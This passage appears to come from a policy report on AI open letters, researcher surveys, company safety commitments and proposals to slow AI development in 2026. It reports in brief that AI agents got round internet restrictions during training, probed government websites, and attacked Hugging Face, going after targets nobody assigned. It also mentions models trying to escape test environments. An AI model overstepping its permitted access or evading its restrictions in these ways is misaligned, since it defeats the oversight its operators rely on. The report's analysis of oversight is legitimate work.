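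The signatories' comments support his view that stronger wording would have divided them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

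Mowshowitz's defence is convincing about the reasons, since these four people can disagree about how dangerous AI is and still all want a way to slow or stop it. It is less convincing about the request itself. "Tools" could mean a treaty with inspectors or a telephone line between two ministries, so a government that wanted to do very little could set up the line and claim to have granted the request.

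One reader of Mowshowitz's blog doubted that the letter would matter. The reader wrote that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023, but that this one was addressed to a government that disliked giving international bodies any control. Another reader, who sometimes advises policymakers, replied that policymakers know they can't judge the subject themselves, so public signals from experts help them justify acting.

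### People who want no slowdown

Opponents had reasons to reject even the preparations. Axios cited the financial risk, since about 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Companies and officials also feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead, but the signatories had asked for an international effort for that reason.

Other critics distrusted whoever would have the power to slow or stop AI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, was responding to Amodei's later proposals for legislation, but his argument also applies to this request. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expected big companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

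Officials who can stop training could use that power to favour a friend's company or punish a critic's. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic that year gave the industry a reason to take this worry seriously. Published criteria and appeals to a court would reduce the danger but not remove it. The complaint about newcomers is weaker if the rules, like California's SB 1047, cover only models too expensive for most start-ups to train.

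### Pauses for repairs

The companies did slow down somewhat in 2026, mostly because of problems in their own systems. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's "Path to Astra", published in September, said the pause lasted two weeks and covered only reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September OpenAI announced a broader halt for its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the halt to an agent that had got round internet restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites.

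Anthropic gave a different reason for its main delay, which moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was too slow. The company had already moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

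Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause may gain less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and some of their findings will go into the January run. Continued research of this kind would have weakened the six-month pause proposed in 2023. In November, Anthropic also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and sold shares to the public for the first time, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

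These pauses did not reassure everyone inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. They spoke to a journalist two years after *A Right to Warn* asked for better channels for raising concerns.

### Amodei's case for going slower

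Amodei argued for slowing down in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had given them. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

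He also explains why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave, and researchers can learn from them. He thinks that if slowing down gained an extra year or two, they could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better account of how to use the time than the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave in 2023. But it assumes that lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones, which Soares's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt.

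The essay proposes three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, those in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to admitting outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this let others watch Anthropic without obliging it to slow down, and that any real slowdown depended on somebody else. The objection was fair in September, but the later delay weakened it.

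In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may use the new model for safety and security research.

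The speed limit is the most precise proposal in either essay. A 60-day wait would allow a company at most six generations of self-improvement a year, however fast its AI worked. A 90-day wait would allow four, and a 14-day wait 26. The voluntary version would therefore hardly slow a company that produces a new model every few months, but it would begin to matter if AI cut that interval to a few weeks. Companies could also try to evade the limit by splitting one large improvement into several, each too small to trigger the wait, so a law would need to measure the total gain.

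Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would support a pause that included every country. If so, his objection is about China, and diplomacy might remove it. Otherwise, he must think the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger even when nobody else can pull ahead. Representative Greg Casar thought Amodei's whole plan was too weak. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

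### Evaluators with desks and badges

Any agreement to slow down needs someone to check that companies keep it, which is the purpose of embedded evaluators. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where a regulator's staff sometimes work inside the bank. Staff from an outside organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, would have desks, badges, company computers and about the same access as the company's own risk teams. They would examine how the company trains models as well as the finished product, and report incidents. They could publish their findings without the company's approval. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad.

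Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". That reply did not commit his company to anything. Altman's promise is some evidence for Amodei's theory that competitors copy good practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

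Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz, who called the promise excellent, reports that neither company has given them employees' full access, because both want to protect their intellectual property. The same conflict appeared in the 2024 letter, whose signatories agreed to respect trade secrets. It matters more here because an evaluator who can't see part of a training process can't tell whether the company is using that part to break a speed limit.

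### Washington and Beijing

*Pacing the Frontier* addressed the American government, but President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's first essay and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In China, the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to keep Chinese AI down and preserve American dominance.

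The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his second essay. Trump also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that month, but it contained no agreement with another country.

The request in *Pacing the Frontier* has three parts, and each development can be checked against them:

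| Development | Does the American government support it? | Is it international? | Would it help to pace AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | No, the companies chose them | No | They slow one company for a while |
| Embedded evaluators | The accord encourages something similar | No | Yes, by checking whether companies keep their promises |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait | Only if Congress adopts it | No | Yes, by limiting how fast AI improves itself |
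| US–China channel and dialogue | Yes | Yes, between two countries | Not yet, since reporting an accident doesn't slow anyone |

None of them meets the request. The dialogue comes closest, because it is the only one that has the American government's support and includes another country. Two countries might be enough to begin with, since Ball thought the United States and China could start without a global agreement. To grant the request, their officials would have to move from reporting accidents to working out how each side could check the other's training runs.

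John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added beside his signature that he wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. The companies have done better on this request. Evaluators and a 14-day wait are early versions of such mechanisms, and companies can test whether they work during diplomatic negotiations.

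## Who signs, and what a signature shows

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had little in common with the professors who signed the first AI letter in 2015. Organisers have approached different people for each text, so the names on a list depend on whom they asked and allowed to sign, as well as on what people believe.

### From professors to preachers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered its first signatures in 2015 from AI scientists and safety researchers, and teachers and artists joined later. Only about one in seven signatories of that summer's letter on autonomous weapons worked in AI or robotics. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that FLI approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before publishing the 2023 pause letter. Once anyone could sign, people from across the technology world did, along with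 some from outside it, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000 within two months, but FLI now displays 31,810, probably because it leaves out names that did not pass its checks.

FLI also recruited politicians, evangelical leaders and celebrities to sign the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025. The lists narrowed again in 2026. The July letter was for staff of frontier companies, and academic scientists wrote *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* in October. Its signatories give academic titles and institutions in countries from Chile to Estonia. They include Thomas Dietterich, who received one of FLI's research grants in 2015, and Ron Deibert of the Citizen Lab in Toronto, which investigates digital spying.

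A list of specialists is better evidence on a technical question, while a broad list is better evidence of political support. Prince Harry's signature doesn't help a senator judge whether anyone could control superintelligence, but seeing Steve Bannon and Susan Rice on the same list shows her that a prohibition has supporters in both parties.

The table below shows how the agreement of 2015 broke down among well-known individuals. "Weapons" means at least one of the three texts on autonomous weapons. If a text appears in neither column, the person may or may not have signed it.

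| Person | Signed | Absent from |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI academic | Research (2015), weapons, pause (2023), extinction (2023), red lines (2025), superintelligence (2025) | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI academic, formerly at Google | Research, weapons, extinction, red lines, superintelligence | – |
| Stuart Russell, AI academic | Research, weapons, pause, extinction, red lines, superintelligence | – |
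| Elon Musk, company founder | Research, weapons, pause | Extinction, red lines |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Research, weapons, extinction | – |
| Yann LeCun, AI academic, formerly at Meta | Research | Pause, extinction |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research | Pause |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Extinction | Pause, red lines |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Extinction, pacing (2026) | Red lines |
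| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Red lines, pacing | – |

LeCun and Yudkowsky both declined to sign the pause letter, LeCun because he opposed slowing research and Yudkowsky because he thought six months was far too short. The list of signatories does not show these reasons. The table also shows a difference within OpenAI. Altman signed a one-sentence statement that committed him to nothing specific, but he did not join his chief scientist in signing the call for binding red lines.

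### Why people signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two computer science students at MIT, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. Their study, written for a course in spring 2023, is not peer-reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, since they expected those emails to get through. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and report speaking to 21 signatories.

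Struckman and Kupiec write that "almost none" of these people signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Many liked the idea of a pause, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner called it "a particularly wise decision". But "more than a few" thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and its reasons were wrong, but he expected the famous names to give the letter public impact. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

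The signatories mainly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. All the signatories in the study agreed that AI was developing too fast, and none wanted to leave it entirely to the free market.

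Only a few interviewees were mainly worried about extinction. Most mentioned lost jobs, and many worried about misinformation, fraud, or a few companies gaining too much power. Others feared that people would become attached to chatbots or stop trusting what they read. Several thought it was bad engineering to release systems that nobody understood. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge wouldn't just build one and let the public try it.

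Winfield was also angry about how companies treated the low-paid workers who filter disturbing content. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues raised the same issue as one of their main complaints against the letter. Some signatories and critics had similar worries but disagreed about whether signing would help.

These findings are suggestive at best. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is tiny and biased, and people with public email addresses are disproportionately academics. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May, when it was already clear that no company would pause. Some signatories may have hoped for more in March and later remembered expecting less. Even so, it would be a serious mistake to treat Vardi's signature as support for everything in the letter.

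### One in ten at Anthropic

On the evening *Pacing the Frontier* came out, the AI researcher Andrew Trask worked out what share of each company's staff had signed. He searched the letter's web page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. The first three columns of numbers below show his figures, as reproduced by Mowshowitz.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff | Share of researchers (invented example) |
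|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 12% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 7% |

The LinkedIn totals include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, who may never have considered signing a letter about automated research. The last column shows what share of researchers would have signed if a quarter of each company's staff did AI research and nine in ten signatories came from that quarter. Anthropic would then have about 1,392 researchers, of whom about 491 signed, or 35 per cent. Both assumptions are made up, but the share among researchers will be higher than the share of all staff as long as researchers are more likely to sign than their colleagues. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about seniority, noting that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people at these companies signed.

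Other errors push the figures up. A search for "Anthropic" also matches a comment by somebody at OpenAI. Trask labelled his third row "Google / DeepMind", but his staff total of 10,219 is far too small for all of Google. If he counted signatories from the rest of Google but divided by DeepMind's staff alone, he overstated DeepMind's share.

The 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff who had not signed when Trask counted did not necessarily oppose the letter. He counted on the day of the launch, and nearly 200 more people signed across all companies within a few days. Other employees may not have seen it, may avoid public statements, or may have wanted a stronger text. Some surely opposed it, but the list doesn't show how many.

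The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff may be more worried than OpenAI's, since the company attracts people who care about safety. But they could also see that their chief executive had signed and their employer had publicly endorsed the letter, so they had little reason to fear that signing would harm their careers. OpenAI endorsed the letter too, whereas Google had not commented when the first reports appeared.

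### What the wider field thinks

A survey also records the answers of people who disagree. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

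The median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety. So the signatories of the 2015 research letter and the 2023 extinction sentence expressed views that are common in the field.

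Researchers who want to slow down are less typical. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Faster and slower progress each got 34 per cent, and the current pace got 29 per cent. Support for "much slower" had risen since 2023, but only from 5 to 9 per cent. A politician who saw only the pause letter could easily have overestimated how many researchers agreed with it.

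In the same survey, 83 per cent of researchers thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. These results are compatible, because someone can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still worry mostly about something else.

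Opinion may have changed since December 2024, which was before an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and almost 40 per cent wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). But even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the increase from 34 per cent could be chance.

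Surveys may also attract more answers from worried researchers. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked the 2023 survey for this bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but nobody can check whether those who didn't answer held different opinions.

Self-selection can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard put the risk at about 50 per cent beforehand, ten times the median among researchers in 2023. The gap may have other causes, including slightly different wording and more than two years of progress in AI. But people who sign a letter about extinction select themselves in much the same way as people who attend an event about it.

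The surveys also largely miss the people who build frontier models. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and frontier companies now publish less. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts on AI risk, only nine participants worked at such a company. Letters by employees partly fill this gap, which matters because company researchers and academics seem to hold different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. This difference may help to explain why employees wrote about runaway acceleration in July 2026 and professors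 wrote about containment in October.

### Tools and agents

Severin Field had earlier looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group expects future AI to be a tool without goals of its own and thinks we can always switch it off, while the other expects advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. LeCun is a good example of the first group and Hinton of the second.

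The least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term covers the tendency to avoid shutdown, which the 2015 research priorities had discussed. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. His sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

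Among his respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both. Signature counts therefore need careful reading, because someone who holds both views could honestly sign the 2023 sentence on extinction and also think that most people who talk about extinction exaggerate.

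### Evidence, signal or self-interest?

Signatures are good expert evidence when the signatories have worked on the problem the text describes. Professors of computer security know whether disconnecting a test machine from the internet would contain a model, but nobody has comparable experience of human extinction. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hinton considers a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade reasonable, but also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

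Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. She is right that no experiment could refute a 10 per cent chance of extinction. But researchers can test some of the claims behind it, such as whether models try to escape their test environments, and on those claims experts deserve more trust than other signatories. A large number of expert signatures adds less than it seems to, because the judgements of people who have read the same papers and seen one another's names are not fully independent.

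A signature can also show colleagues that a view is safe to voice. Five researchers might all agree with a letter but differ in how many names they need to see before signing. If the first needs none, the second one, the third two, and so on, all five will sign. But if the second is on holiday, only the first will sign, even though all five still agree with the letter. Organisers can avoid this by collecting prominent names privately before they publish.

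Some evidence suggests that people in AI companies wait for one another before signing. In 2024, Neel Nanda was the only current employee to sign *A Right to Warn* by name. Two years later, he signed *Pacing the Frontier* with more than a thousand others and wrote that he was glad to see consensus across the companies. The later letter was also easier to sign because it didn't accuse employers of anything.

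In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that its executives expressed fears in private that they softened for the press. Several researchers then backed him publicly, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. One was Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. Social pressure can also add names to a letter, because the last member of a team may find it awkward to refuse once most of the others have signed.

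Self-interest can explain some signatures. Companies may benefit from warnings about their own products, and a safety researcher may hope for more funding. But it explains little about the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, most of whom were academics with no frontier model to advertise. Self-interest can also keep people from signing, such as an engineer whose employer dislikes the letter.

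The anonymous surveys are a useful check on motives. Respondents to AI Impacts get no publicity for giving a frightening answer, and half of them still put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10 per cent or more, so advertising can't explain their answers. A subtler interest is harder to rule out, since people like to believe that their own field is important.

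## Enforcement and the fate of company promises

People who sign an open letter rarely face consequences if nothing comes of it. Most of the letters since 2015 name nobody to check what happens next and set no penalty, so critics object that they are easy to sign and to break. This objection is hard to test on a letter whose signatories ask somebody else to act. It is easier to test on companies' promises, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have signed three sets of voluntary commitments with governments, and researchers have scored the companies on the two older sets.

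### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple followed a year later. The White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their promises, which included attacking their own models in search of flaws, sharing information about dangers, protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding outsiders who report problems, and publishing what their models can and can't do.

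In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves whether companies had kept their promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

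The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. This gap is serious because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. (The paper gives the average for this promise as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but only 17 fits the company scores it reports.) The next weakest promise, at 34 per cent, was to reward outsiders for reporting problems, which is odd because such a reward is useless unless people know about it.

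A company can get a low score without having broken its promises. Companies had promised to publish only some of this information, and one that protects its model weights well may have good reason to keep the details secret. High scores need caution too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they had no models that produce either. Every company had reported what its models could do, but each had reason to do so anyway for marketing. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse. The companies had promised only to work on "protecting children", so almost any step in that direction counted.

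The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group about 45 per cent. Signing early may have made companies try harder, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better.

### Frameworks on paper

The companies made further promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, and four joined later. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

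This promise is much easier to check than the Asilomar principle on racing, because it specifies a date and a document that anyone can look for. Many companies missed the date or left out part of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

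Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of that year. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having failed to honour the commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts only six failures. The two papers probably differ over IBM and Samsung. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a framework about AI that runs on its devices.

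Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, also judged the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table lists the frameworks' scores alongside those for the White House promises for the eight companies in both studies.

| Company | White House promises, evidence of fulfilment | Safety framework, strength of content |
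|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The White House scores measure whether a company had done something towards a loosely worded promise, while the framework scores measure how close its plans come to the standards of a nuclear plant, so the drop from left to right doesn't mean that companies got worse. Few young industries would do well by nuclear standards. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18, so the companies could do much better without inventing anything. SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest because it helped to write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 per cent.

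The frameworks are weakest where a company would have to restrict its own actions. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Almost none commit to looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, not how they behaved, but their report also describes how xAI changed its framework. The draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking. The final framework, released in August, did not include the thresholds. xAI may have removed them for other reasons, but a threshold does not constrain a company that can remove it after a model exceeds it.

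### Twenty-two days

The best-documented dispute over a promise concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 25 March 2025 Google released the model to the public and described it as its most capable yet. It did so without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a model. The campaign group PauseAI's briefing *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes what followed. On 3 April the head of product for Gemini explained that Google considered the release "experimental". Google published a card on 16 April, 22 days after the model, but the card didn't mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google added that "third party external testers" had taken part, but it didn't name them.

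In August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British legislators called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they wanted Google to do three things:

- count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable
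- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and say when they did so

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5.

Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on the clause. The companies promised to assess risks before releasing a model, which Google said it had done, but they did not promise to publish the results by a particular date. PauseAI has a stronger case on the clause in which companies promise to explain how outsiders, such as governments, are involved in assessing risks. In April Google declined to tell a reporter whether the British institute had tested the model, and it gave a clear answer only after 60 legislators complained.

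Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to report on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Fortune (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Meta's card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". The promises of 2023 and 2024 covered only frontier models, so a company could avoid them by deciding that its model was not one.

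Companies can therefore face minor consequences for breaking promises. Google had to defend itself in the press and disclose a piece of information it had been withholding, but it paid no fine, kept the model on sale and did not admit wrongdoing.

### Promises that companies took back

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to learning how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led that work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told journalists that it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

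OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, even if the company had kept it. Suppose a company can do 100 units of computing in the first year and doubles its capacity every year. Over four years it can do 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. A fifth of the original capacity does 20 units a year, or 80 in total, which is about 5 per cent of the four-year total. Outsiders couldn't have checked whether OpenAI kept the promise, because it did not publish how it divided its chips between projects.

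Anthropic changed a more important promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it promised not to continue training more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Stelling and colleagues had given the previous version their highest score.

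Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe. Google had also cited competition when it dropped its promise about weapons. The argument has some force, because one company's pause does little about other companies' models. But if every company adopted the same rule, at most one would ever have to pause, because at most one can have a significant lead. None would have to pause when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measured their risks against their competitors', which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

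The Seoul text gave Anthropic some room to weaken its pledge. Its signatories said that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would explain any changes publicly, and Anthropic did explain its change. However, the promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't contain has no exception for companies that are behind their competitors. Companies can also be more cautious than their promises require. Nine months after weakening the pledge, Anthropic delayed its next big training run.

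### A "morally binding" accord

The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX.

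The accord fits on one page. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. They will monitor their models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will check it again.
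4. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

This is an improvement on 2023, when the companies agreed to no checker. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord does not set a common testing method. It also has no penalty if an auditor finds a dangerous flaw and the board accepts it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Infobae reported that the scientists who wrote the October letter on cybersecurity also considered voluntary commitments insufficient.

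The accord may even have made a law less likely in the short run. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the accord came amid growing calls for regulation and that the White House chose a lighter approach. The signatories did allow for later legislation, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

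Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, the companies were to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they would monitor their models. By 31 January 2027, they were to have minimum standards for their controls and would "aim" to have the board committees meet. These deadlines make the accord much easier to check, but their order is a little strange, since a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit.

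An auditor also needs something specific to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares ways of reviewing a company's promises. A reviewer can grade the promises as written, but vague ones are hard to measure and two reviewers may disagree. Alternatively, the company can first turn each promise into controls, as banks do for their accounts. "We protect our model weights" might become "no more than 30 named employees can copy the weights, and a security officer reviews the access log every week". An auditor can check that in an afternoon. Companies could still choose easy controls, so someone outside the company should have a say in them.

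### Do principles change what people do?

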